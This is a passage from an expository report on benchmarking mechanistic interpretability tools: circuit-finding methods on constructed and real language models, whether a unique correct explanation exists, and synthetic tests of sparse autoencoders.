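| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP, counterfactual ablation | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| EAP, learned ablation | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 | – | – |
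| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP for nodes | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG for nodes | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| UGS | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |

Learned ablation replaces a component's output with a fixed vector trained to do as little harm as possible. The dashes mark combinations that would have needed too much time or memory.

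Several tools did reasonably well everywhere. The version of EAP-IG that blends activations had the best score on the known circuit, and its CMD was 0.03 or lower on all four language models. EAP for nodes did badly everywhere. Mueller and colleagues think node-based tools struggle because including a node means including all its outgoing edges, so the circuit can't be small. Because this weakness comes from the tool's design, it makes sense that it would appear in both constructed and real models.

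Information flow routes are the clearest case of success on a constructed model that didn't carry over to real ones. They scored 0.71 on the known circuit, the same as the version of EAP-IG that blends inputs. On IOI in the four language models, however, their CMDs were between 0.42 and 0.83, while that version of EAP-IG had CMDs between 0.01 and 0.04 (lower is better). On Gemma and Llama, information flow routes did worse than random scores. They did better on arithmetic in Llama, with a CMD of 0.22 against 0.75 for random scores, but their CMDs on the multiple-choice and science questions were between 0.48 and 0.76.

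A possible reason is that the constructed model does little except IOI. If most of the information moving through a network concerns one task, a tool that follows the largest flows will find that task's circuit without using any information about the task. A language model also processes grammar, topic and much else, so its largest flows may have nothing to do with names. If this is right, a single-task model is too easy a test for any tool that ignores the task, and comparing the tool's output with the known circuit could not have revealed the problem.

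Exact patching had the opposite result. Its score on the known circuit was 0.28, the lowest in the table and well below random scores, but it had the best CMD of any tool on GPT-2 small. It did poorly again on Qwen-2.5, at 0.49.

Gupta and colleagues claim that a tool that can't find accurate circuits in small constructed models won't give faithful results in large ones. Exact patching looks like a counterexample, but not a decisive one, because GPT-2 small is not a state-of-the-art model and a low CMD doesn't prove that exact patching found the edges GPT-2 normally uses.

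### Why exact patching did so badly

Exact patching's poor scores are surprising because it measures directly what EAP only estimates. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and it tests each edge separately, which may not predict what happens when many edges are ablated together. They add that UGS, which considers many edges at once, was not the best tool either.

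A shortage of examples could explain the result on Qwen, which has about four times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. That explanation is less convincing for the constructed model, which is small and should have been quick to run. Small gradients can't be the cause, since exact patching doesn't use gradients. ACDC also patches individual edges and was among the best tools on InterpBench.

Exact patching's score of 0.28 is also well below the 0.5 or so that a random ranking would get. It ranked a false edge above a true one 72% of the time, so reversing its list would have scored 0.72. The error may therefore be systematic. For example, an edge that pushes against the right answer has a negative effect, so ranking edges by value instead of size would put it at the bottom of the list even if it belongs to the circuit. This is only a guess, but a researcher could easily check it on a model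 with a known circuit by looking at which edges were in the wrong place. It is much harder to find out why the same tool did badly on Qwen.

### Rank correlations

Rank correlation measures how similarly two tests order the tools. It is 1 if the orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The values below were calculated for this report from the rounded IOI scores that Mueller and colleagues published, leaving out random scores and treating equal scores as ties.

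| Tools included | Known circuit and GPT-2 small | Known circuit and Qwen-2.5 | GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | −0.03 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Nine, without exact patching | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.89 |

When all ten tools are included, their order on the known circuit does not predict their order on GPT-2 small, but it predicts their order on Qwen-2.5 fairly well. It does so better than the order on GPT-2 small does, even though GPT-2 small is a real language model, which seems a good argument for constructed models. Anyone who had used GPT-2 small to choose a tool for Qwen might have chosen exact patching.

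If exact patching is removed, the two language models then agree closely, at 0.89, and the known circuit agrees only moderately with each of them. The conclusion is not strong because it depends so heavily on this one tool, which also had fewer examples than the others.

Seven of the tools have IOI scores on all four language models. For these seven, the same calculation gives correlations between scores on the known circuit and scores on the language models of 0.47 for GPT-2 small, 0.67 for Qwen, 0.67 for Gemma and 0.62 for Llama. Correlations between pairs of language models are all at least 0.92. For these tools, scores on one language model predicted scores on another much better than scores on the constructed model did.

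All of these comparisons concern IOI, however, and results on real models are less consistent when the task changes. On IOI in Llama, counterfactual EAP and both versions of EAP-IG had a CMD of 0.01. On the harder science questions in the same model, EAP had a CMD of 0.18, while the two versions of EAP-IG had 0.22 and 0.37, so averaging gradients, which did no harm on IOI, apparently made results worse. Across the seven tools, results on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.58 for results on the known IOI circuit and the science questions.

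The constructed model therefore has some predictive value, but less than a real model, and even this conclusion is tentative. Two unrelated rankings of ten tools would have a correlation of 0.65 or stronger, positive or negative, about one time in twenty, and with seven tools that threshold rises to nearly 0.8. Seven of the ten tools are also variants of EAP, so the tools aren't independent. Many scores on the real models are tied or differ by only 0.01, so their order means little.

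The known-circuit column may be noisy too, because random scores got 0.44 there instead of about 0.5. If chance can move a score that much, the gap between 0.71 and 0.74 is too small to interpret.

### Effects of the scoring measure

MIB uses edge AUROC on the constructed model but a different measure on the language models, because edge AUROC needs a known circuit. A low correlation between the two sets of scores could therefore mean that tools behave differently on real models, or that the two measures assess different things even on the same model.

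Tan and colleagues scored several tools on the same 16 constructed models by both measures, so their results can be used to examine the second possibility. One of the tools is their adaptation of PGExplainer, a method that trains a small network to score edges so that the highest-scoring ones preserve the model's output. The table gives averages over the 16 models.

| Tool | Edge AUROC (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
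|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.956 | 0.043 |
| EAP-IG | 0.949 | 0.054 |
| EAP | 0.896 | 0.168 |
| PGExplainer | 0.879 | 0.105 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.847 | 0.047 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.819 | 0.138 |

The edge version of subnetwork probing ranks fifth by edge AUROC but second by CMD, while EAP ranks third by edge AUROC but last by CMD. The rank correlation between the two measures is 0.43, as calculated for this report. This comparison involves no language model, so the choice of measure alone can produce about as much disagreement as MIB found between constructed and real models.

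The reason is fairly clear for subnetwork probing. It trains its masks to preserve the model's behaviour, and CMD rewards that. But as Tan and colleagues point out, a set of edges can preserve the behaviour without containing the known circuit's edges, and edge AUROC penalises a tool for choosing such a set.

Six tools is a very small sample, and these tools and models are different from the ones in MIB, so the 0.43 can't be used to correct MIB's correlations. But it does mean that a low correlation in MIB isn't good evidence against constructed models. Calculating CMD on the constructed model as well would solve this problem, because only the model would change.

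The choice of ablation also complicates the comparison. On the known circuit, EAP with mean ablation and EAP with learned ablation scored slightly higher than EAP with counterfactual ablation, but on GPT-2 small their CMDs were about ten times that of the counterfactual version. Tools do better on MIB when they use the same kind of ablation as the benchmark, so much of the gap between these three on GPT-2 small may come from how well their ablation matches the evaluation's.

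Replacing CMD with CPR, MIB's other measure, doesn't improve the agreement. Over the same ten tools on IOI, the correlation with the known circuit stays at −0.03 for GPT-2 small and falls from 0.65 to 0.27 for Qwen. The drop for Qwen is partly due to EAP with counterfactual ablation, which has a fairly good CMD there but a CPR of 0.26, slightly below the 0.28 for random scores. Whether a tool looks useful can therefore depend on the measure, even on a single real model.

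Results on constructed models also sometimes conflict with each other. EAP did poorly when Gupta and colleagues tested it, but Tan and colleagues found that it beat both versions of subnetwork probing on edge AUROC. The two groups used different selections of InterpBench models, and Tan and colleagues first adjusted each tool's settings on separate models.

The ranking of tools also depends on how edge AUROC is calculated. The scores in the table above use every cutoff a tool provides. When Tan and colleagues used only the ten circuit sizes from MIB, ACDC fell from first place to behind PGExplainer by median score. Researchers need a ranking that stays stable under this kind of change before they ask whether it transfers to language models.

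### The 2025 shared task

In 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop invited researchers to submit methods to MIB, which could have added many tools to the comparison. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams submitted eight circuit-finding methods.

Mondorf and colleagues combined existing tools. One version averages the scores from EAP and the two kinds of EAP-IG. Another uses EAP-IG scores as the starting point for Edge Pruning, so that the slower method needs less training. Their hybrid version averages all four sets of scores.

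Nikankin and colleagues worked on how to select a circuit from edge scores. They noticed that an edge's EAP-IG score could be positive on one sample of prompts and negative on another, so they resampled the data and dropped edges whose scores had unstable signs. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges with large positive scores, and selected the circuit with an optimisation method instead of a greedy search.

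Brunello and colleagues scored complete paths from input to output instead of individual edges.

| Method | IOI in GPT-2 small, CMD | IOI in Qwen-2.5, CMD |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Mondorf and colleagues, hybrid | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Brunello and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.57 |

Like exact patching, the path-scoring method intervenes directly on what components send to each other, and it also scores excellently on GPT-2 small and poorly on Qwen. Two methods are not many, but the shared result makes it less likely that exact patching failed on Qwen purely because of an unlucky sample. Methods of this kind may have some difficulty with Qwen that they don't have with GPT-2 small. If so, testing them on GPT-2 small, the most studied language model in the field, is misleading.

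The other submissions perform almost identically on IOI because existing tools had left so little room for improvement. Results vary more on other tasks. On multiple-choice questions in Llama, the method by Nikankin and colleagues had a CMD of 0.45, compared with 0.14 for the version of EAP-IG that blends inputs. Arad and colleagues see no clear winner, since the method by Nikankin and colleagues did especially well on CMD and the hybrid method did best on CPR.

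None of the submissions has a score on the known circuit, so the shared task adds no pairs of scores to the ten that MIB already had. This is a missed opportunity, because the constructed model is small and would probably have taken the least compute to include. The path-scoring method's score there would have been particularly interesting. If it had also been poor, the known circuit would have correctly predicted poor results on Qwen for two unusual methods that scored very well on GPT-2 small.

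### A tool trained on constructed models

Whether success transfers to real models matters most for a tool that learns from constructed ones. Tan and colleagues built such a tool, Graph Circuit Learning. It trains on many models whose circuits are known and then predicts the circuit of a model it has not seen, while other circuit-finding tools start afresh on each model.

The method works on the model's graph of components and edges. For each edge, it takes the activations on an original input and a contrasting one, what the edge carries in each case, and the gradients. A graph neural network, which passes information between connected parts of a graph, uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the edge belongs to the circuit. Passing information this way should help when one edge's importance depends on another, as with redundant edges.

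Training such a tool takes many models with known circuits, and these are scarce. InterpBench has 86 models, but Tan and colleagues excluded 48 of them because, at the level of detail used for scoring, they had the same circuits as eight others. Averaging a tool's scores over the whole collection therefore counts a few circuits many times.

Tan and colleagues tried to add 30 models by training networks to follow programs from TracrBench. In 21 cases the trained network failed to reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs, and one program took too long to compile, which left eight models. Making many semi-synthetic models is evidently harder than compiling programs, which limits how quickly researchers can fix the shortage.

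The training set had 25 models and the test set had 16, and models with related programs or circuits were kept in the same set. One of 46 versions of the tool was selected by its performance within the training set, and its median edge AUROC on the test models was 0.946. Without any connections between edges, the median fell to 0.926, so the connections seem to help a little.

By this measure the new tool is competitive with the established ones, but the score overstates its performance because the true circuit contains only 5.7% of the edges in the median test model. When Tan and colleagues limited each tool to as many edges as the true circuit has, the new tool had a median precision of 0.534 and a median recall of 0.462, compared with 0.708 and 0.562 for ACDC.

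Nobody has tested the tool on a real model, and Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to semi-synthetic ones. There is reason to expect difficulty with real models, because every circuit in the training set comes from a RASP program and was learned through the same strict training procedure. The tool may have learned what circuits look like in general, or it may have learned to recognise traces that this procedure leaves in a network. Results on the test models can't show which, because those models were made in the same way. Earlier tools could be fitted to such traces only through their developers' choice of settings, but this one is trained directly on networks that contain them.

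The tool's description of edges also depends on the constructed models having no layer normalisation, which lets the tool calculate what an edge carries with a fixed linear map. Most language models do have layer normalisation, so the same description is only approximate for them.

Size may matter less than one would expect. The largest graph in the training set had 262 edges and the largest in the test set had 1,520, so the tool was tested on some models larger than any it was trained on, although a language model is far larger than either.

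Tan and colleagues suggest trying larger, real models next and judging the results by faithfulness where no correct circuit is available. That would be a hard test for this tool, which already does poorly on faithfulness in the constructed models, with an average CMD of 0.179 compared with 0.043 for ACDC.

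## Whether there is one correct answer to score against

If several circuits or algorithms explain a network's behaviour equally well, scoring a tool against only one of them is unfair, because the tool would be marked wrong for reporting any of the others. This objection also applies to real models, where researchers often compare a tool's circuit with one that people found by hand.

### Two paths that each suffice

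The problem appears even in a very small network. Suppose the input x is either 0 or 1 and the network has to output x. Two heads, P and Q, each copy x, and a later MLP outputs the larger of the two copies. If we keep P and ablate Q, the result depends on what replaces Q's output, as it did when researchers rescored the IOI circuit.

| What replaces Q's output | Output when x = 1 | Output when x = 0 | Smallest circuit that is right both times |
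|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 0 | P alone or Q alone |
| Its mean, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | P and Q together |
| Its value on the other input | 1 | 1 | P and Q together |

Under zero ablation, there are two smallest circuits, and they have no head in common. If the answer key lists the edges of both heads, a tool that reports only P's edges has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.5, even though its circuit always gives the right output. Under the other two ablations, the same tool has left out edges that the circuit needs, because without them the circuit fails when x = 0.

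Researchers who agree on zero ablation may still disagree about whether a circuit should be minimal or complete. A minimal circuit has no parts that can be removed without changing its output, so P alone is minimal but P and Q together are not. A complete circuit contains everything the model can use for the task, which here means both P and Q. To apply the completeness test that Wang and colleagues used on IOI, we can remove P from both the circuit and the model. The circuit that contained only P then outputs 0 for x = 1, but the model still outputs 1 through Q, so P alone is incomplete.

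One compromise is to keep a head if removing it matters after at least one combination of other components has been removed. P then belongs in the circuit because removing it matters once Q is gone. But the number of combinations doubles with every extra component, so nobody could check them all in a large model.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this kind of ambiguity in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. They borrowed the term "identifiability" from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. They call an explanation identifiable if no incompatible explanation meets the same criteria. They call two explanations of the same behaviour incompatible if they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different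 parts of the network.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They trained it in the ordinary way to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then searched for explanations in two ways, which correspond to two approaches to interpretability research.

One way is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subnetwork by itself and kept those that got every answer right. For each one, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR. They accepted a reading if, for every neuron, labelling the inputs as 0s and 1s and applying the gate gave the same result as running the neuron and labelling its output.

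The other way is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. One algorithm for XOR is "at least one input is 1, but not both". To test whether certain neurons hold the result of one of its steps, Méloux and colleagues used interchange interventions. They ran the algorithm and the network on one input, but gave the step and the neurons the values they take on a second input. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of these swaps for which the algorithm and the network give the same output. XOR has four possible inputs, so there are 16 swaps for each step.

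| What they searched for | Criterion | How many met it perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Same answers as the full network when run alone | 85 |
| Readings of a circuit as logic gates | Every neuron agrees with its gate | 535.8 per circuit on average, 45,543 in total |
| Places in the network for two chosen algorithms | Algorithm and network agree on every swap | 159 |

Both of the chosen algorithms had at least one perfect match, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

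Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment on several logic gates, using networks with hidden layers of two to five neurons. Among networks with at least one explanation, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit with exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match for an algorithm. The circuit figures are underestimates because the experiment included only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

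Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. A language model is far larger than these networks but also has far more to do, so it isn't clear whether it would have more explanations or fewer. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to language models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show why.

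They also tried a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers. However, they had designed these layers to be tiny, about the size of the XOR network, so this is weak evidence about large models.

### How different the explanations are

The counts exaggerate the problem because many of the explanations are near-duplicates. The circuits did not have to be minimal, so adding a component that does nothing turns one perfect circuit into another. Méloux and colleagues considered keeping only the sparsest circuits, but report that this still left more than one explanation. They also doubt that an explanation should be rejected for having one more node than an entirely different one.

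Many of the readings overlap as well. For one circuit in another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings. In some, a certain neuron computes NOR, which is 1 only if both inputs are 0, and in others it computes NAND, which is 1 unless both inputs are 1. The cutoffs they give for separating 0 from 1 imply that the neuron's activation is highest when neither input is 1, lower when one is, and lowest when both are. With a high cutoff the neuron computes NOR, and with a low one it computes NAND. The neuron's activation apparently depends on how many inputs are 1, which a gate with two values can't express, so both readings are partial descriptions of the same fact.

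Other readings differ only for states that no input to the network produces. For example, two of the 24 are identical except for the gate at the output neuron, and those two gates disagree only when both neurons feeding into it are 0. A researcher could force both neurons to 0 and see which gate fits, but the result would describe a state that the network never reaches by itself.

The algorithms in this network are also less varied than they look. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four matched the network perfectly. All four combine "both inputs are 1" with "at least one input is 1", or the negations of these, so they could reasonably be called one algorithm written in four ways. The location is still ambiguous, since either of two neurons could hold "at least one input is 1".

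This is only one network, and other networks may have explanations that differ more. But even here, scoring against an answer key with one neuron as the answer, or with another neuron labeled NOR, would count some correct answers as wrong.

### Testing circuits statistically

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) tests whether six known circuits have the properties an ideal circuit should have, rather than searching for rival explanations. Two of the circuits come from Tracr models, one that computes the proportion of "x" tokens and one that reverses a sequence. The other four come from trained transformers. Two of these are in GPT-2 small, IOI and "greater-than" (completing "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year). The other two are in toy models, one for continuing repeated text and one for predicting variable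 names in Python documentation.

They used three strict tests:

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the full model as the other way round. The tests allowed a probability between 40% and 60%.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit has been removed, the performance of what remains should have no statistical relationship to the full model's performance.
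- **Minimality.** Removing any edge should change the circuit's score more than removing an irrelevant edge does. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit. They counted an edge as unnecessary if the data contradicted the claim that it mattered more than 90% of these.

Both Tracr circuits passed all three tests. The circuit for repeated text passed independence and minimality, the one for Python documentation passed only minimality, and the IOI and greater-than circuits passed none.

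In the Tracr models, the criteria all favour the circuit that the program specifies. In GPT-2 small they do not favour the published circuits, and may not favour any single circuit. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit and about half from the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness. This doesn't show that those edges are mistakes. The minimality test removes one edge at a time, so under zero ablation it would reject P and Q in the two-path network, although both carry the answer. The backup heads in IOI could fail the test for the same reason.

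Passing these tests is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a circuit passes when the data fail to show a problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real one. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outperforms the model, not by how much, so large errors in both directions could cancel out. The tests also don't check whether other circuits would pass, so a circuit that passes all three may not be the only one.

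Shi and colleagues also used easier tests that compare each circuit with random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so they are far from arbitrary. But ablating these circuits did more damage than ablating the entire model when the replacement values came from a contrasting input, though not when they were zero. Perhaps a fully ablated model behaves as it would on the contrasting input, while a partly ablated one has to combine conflicting information. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge the circuit.

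### Planted answers in graph networks

Researchers who study graph neural networks had a similar dispute a few years earlier. These networks take a graph as input, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes. Explanation tools pick out the part of the graph that led to a prediction. PGExplainer, which Tan and colleagues adapted to transformers, began as one of these tools. To test them, researchers generated random graphs, planted a small shape such as a house in each, and trained a network on labels that depended on the shape. They then checked whether the tools picked out the shape.

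Faber and colleagues (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, argued that scoring explanations against a ground truth was often misleading. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a survey, describes their reasons. A network that has to tell shape A from shape B might detect only B and answer "A" otherwise, so no tool could correctly report that the network uses A. A network might also recognise a shape from one corner, so a tool that reported only the corner would be right but would get a lower score.

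High scores can also mislead, because a trivial method such as picking the nearest nodes may find the planted shape without examining the network. The survey mentions a later comparison in which simple baselines almost always beat the specialised tools on these datasets. A tool may also miss the shape if the network has learned the task badly and doesn't use the shape properly.

Most of these problems arise because the researchers put the answer in the data without ensuring that the network would use it. A Tracr model has to use the program because its weights come from it. A semi-synthetic model is constrained too, to a degree that depends on how well the training worked. The criticism applies fully to a model trained in the ordinary way and then scored against a program for the same task, as the one-layer sorting models showed.

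Faber and colleagues still recommended planted answers because they thought the alternative, testing on real data, was worse. With real data, researchers often delete the part of the graph that a tool reports and check whether the prediction changes. But if a label depends on the presence of A or B and a graph contains both, deleting either one doesn't change the prediction, so both look irrelevant, as with P and Q. Deleting parts also produces graphs unlike those the network was trained on. Faber and colleagues therefore built three new synthetic benchmarks designed to avoid the pitfalls, and no tool did well on all three.

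*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) introduced a generator that avoids the same pitfalls, but even with better answer keys, no tool was best on both generated and real data. According to the survey, the tool SubgraphX did best on the generated graphs, while simpler gradient-based methods did better on three real datasets.

There is also some evidence that the choice of score matters less than Faber and colleagues feared. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) compared two ways of scoring tools on three datasets. One used the known answers, and the other measured whether each explanation was necessary and sufficient for the network's prediction. The two rankings of the tools were strongly correlated. However, two of the datasets contain the kind of planted shapes that Faber and colleagues criticised, so the agreement may not extend to harder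 cases.

### What a compiled model still rules out

Supporters of compiled models can accept that a program is only one of the possible true descriptions of a network and still use it to prove other descriptions false. In a compiled model, the weights determine which components can affect the output. Of the ten possible edges in the `frac_prevs` scoring example, three matter under all three kinds of ablation and six never matter. The remaining edge, which carries positions to Attention 2, matters under some kinds of ablation but not others.

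A tool that reports one of the six or misses one of the three is therefore wrong under any of these conventions. Researchers can leave the disputed edge out of the score or publish a separate answer key for each ablation. If a program contains redundant paths, the key can list every acceptable circuit, and a tool that finds any of them can get full marks.

Explanations in words are harder to score. "Attention 2 averages the marks for 'x'" and "Attention 2 counts the 'x' tokens and divides by the number of tokens" describe the same arithmetic, so an answer key that accepted only one would be unfair. But "the model keeps a running total as it moves along the sequence" is false, because one head computes the value for every position at once, without using the total from any other position.

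The reply is less secure for models that aren't purely compiled. Compression changed how the `sort_unique` model stored a variable, and zero ablation revealed extra components in half of the InterpBench models that Gupta and colleagues studied closely. They also note that their training keeps unused components constant only on inputs from the task. Those components may vary on other inputs, so the answer key covers only inputs from the task.

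Compiled models also have clear answers partly because they usually lack the backup components found in trained networks. Existing compilers could probably compile programs with deliberate duplicates, which would make a harder test.

Tan and colleagues (2026) know of no established way to get a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer. They discuss work by Hadad and colleagues, who use formal verification to find minimal circuits that provably agree with a model over a continuous range of inputs. This guarantee is much stronger than a faithfulness score, but the method so far works only on small models, and it doesn't make the circuit unique. For example, in the two-path network under zero ablation, P alone and Q alone are both minimal circuits that agree with the model exactly.

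Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, under which an explanation would have to account for all the network's internal states and justify leaving out any component. That would rule out P alone, since it doesn't account for Q. They also consider dropping the uniqueness requirement and judging explanations by whether they help people predict or control a network. Physicists already accept something similar, since the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics make the same predictions from different starting points.

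But prediction and control can require different explanations. While either P or Q is enough to predict the output of the two-path network, stopping the network from passing on x requires knowing about both, because switching off only one changes nothing.

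## Tests of tools that look for features rather than circuits

Unlike circuit-finding tools, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) returns a list of directions in a network's activations, each meant to stand for something the network represents. To check whether they do, a researcher needs a list of the network's true features, and knowing which heads and MLPs are in a circuit is not enough.

A compiled model comes with a list of its features, since they are the program's variables. Gupta and colleagues think SAEs ought to recover those variables. But the compiled `frac_prevs` model has only two computed variables, each in its own dimension, so an SAE has no overlapping features to separate. InterpBench's single-task models also have too few features, so Gupta and colleagues left SAEs out of their comparison.

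Researchers have mostly responded by generating artificial activations from a list of features instead of taking activations from a network. They train an SAE on the artificial activations and compare the features it finds with the list.

### Activations made from known features

Each feature gets a direction, usually a random one. To make an activation, the researcher picks a few features, multiplies each one's direction by a strength, and adds the results:

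x = Σᵢ bᵢ cᵢ fᵢ

Here fᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is its strength, and bᵢ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if not. When there are more features than dimensions, the activations show superposition.

An SAE is meant to recover the features that make up x. It has a fixed number of units called latents, each with its own direction, and only a few are active on any input. The SAE reconstructs x by multiplying each active latent's direction by how strongly that latent is active, then adding the results. The usual score is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation.

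A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the latents match the features. Suppose "dog" has the direction (1, 0) and "golden retriever" has the direction (0, 1). Every golden retriever is a dog, so the activations are (1, 1) for golden retrievers and (1, 0) for other dogs. An SAE with latents in the directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs both perfectly, with one active latent each time. Latents that matched the features would need two active for a golden retriever. SAE training rewards having few active latents, so it favors the latents that don't match the features.

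This SAE has an explained variance of 1, but its second latent mixes the two features and has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with "golden retriever". Its first latent has exactly the right direction for "dog" but does not activate on golden retrievers. Researchers call this problem feature absorption.

### How many features SAEs recover

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and had it use 20 at a time, to match the true numbers, which nobody knows for a language model.

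They tested four designs. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents on each input. BatchTopK keeps the strongest across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold that each latent has to pass. Matryoshka SAEs have to reconstruct the activation from their first few latents alone as well as from all of them, which encourages those first latents to represent general concepts.

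| Design | Features recovered when all are equally common | Features recovered when some are much rarer |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

When all features were equally common, the three unsuccessful designs still explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When feature frequencies were uneven, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance.

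The 7–9% figure makes the SAEs look worse than they are because it counts every feature equally. In the uneven version, the most common features appear in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. The SAEs recovered almost only the common ones. If an SAE found exactly the most common 8% of features, those would account for about 55% of the times any feature is active. That might be enough to describe what a model usually does, but not to find something it does rarely.

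This defence doesn't work for the version with equal frequencies, where three designs reconstructed much of the activations with almost none of the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues note that this fits older mathematical results that this kind of decomposition need not have a unique solution. With thousands of directions in 100 dimensions, many different sets of 20 can probably approximate the same point.

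### A larger and more realistic test

Features in those experiments were active independently of each other, which is unrealistic. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and added some of the structure they expect in language models. About two thirds of the features belong to trees, where a feature can be active only if its parent is, as with "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever". Features with the same parent are never active at the same time. Some features also tend to be active together.

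They recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because they expect SAEs on language models to also have fewer latents than there are features. They match each latent to the feature with the closest direction and treat the latent as a detector for that feature. The detector's F1 score combines precision and recall, and it is 1 only if the latent is active exactly when the feature is.

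The best SAEs had an average F1 of about 0.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also used the correct labels to train ordinary classifiers on the same activations to detect the 4,096 most common features. These classifiers averaged 0.974, so the activations contained most of the information, but the SAEs didn't fully separate it.

The F1 of 0.88 doesn't contradict the recovery of only 7–9% of features. The F1 score covers only features matched to a latent, whereas Korznikov and colleagues counted every feature, including those the SAE missed. The rarest features in SynthSAEBench are also set to appear in about one activation in 2,000, far more often than the rarest ones in the other test.

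Reconstruction quality was again a poor predictor of feature recovery. Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1 despite reconstructing activations badly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed activations best but recovered features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit's explained variance rose while its F1 fell. It seems to have used the accidental overlap between feature directions to improve its reconstructions. This problem would be very hard to diagnose on a language model.

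The SynthSAEBench paper argues that its benchmark is a minimum test. SAEs assume that features are directions, and in the benchmark they are, so an SAE that fails there is unlikely to work on a language model. Gupta and colleagues made a similar claim about circuit-finding tools. Both claims have the same weakness, since an SAE might benefit from some structure in real activations that the artificial ones lack. But the benchmark does rule out one explanation for failure, which is that a language model's features may not be directions.

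There is some evidence that the results transfer to real models. In language models too, Matryoshka SAEs do well on benchmarks despite poor reconstruction, and Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do poorly on other measures. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that performance on their benchmark does transfer. I think this is too strong, because they compare only a few broad patterns that researchers already knew about, and correctly predicting something new would be more convincing. Elsewhere they are more cautious, and recommend using the benchmark to develop and diagnose SAEs before testing them on real models.

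### Random baselines on real models

With no list of true features for a language model, researchers judge SAEs on real activations by indirect measures. Korznikov and colleagues tested these measures by preventing SAEs from learning some of what they are supposed to learn. An SAE has an encoder, which decides when each latent is active, and a decoder, which holds the latents' directions. They made three restricted versions:

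- **Frozen decoder.** The directions stay random, and only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder.** The patterns that activate each latent stay random, and the SAE learns only thresholds and directions.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction can move, but has to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2. Probing measures how well a single latent can identify a concept such as a person's profession. Editing measures whether changing latents can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

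| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

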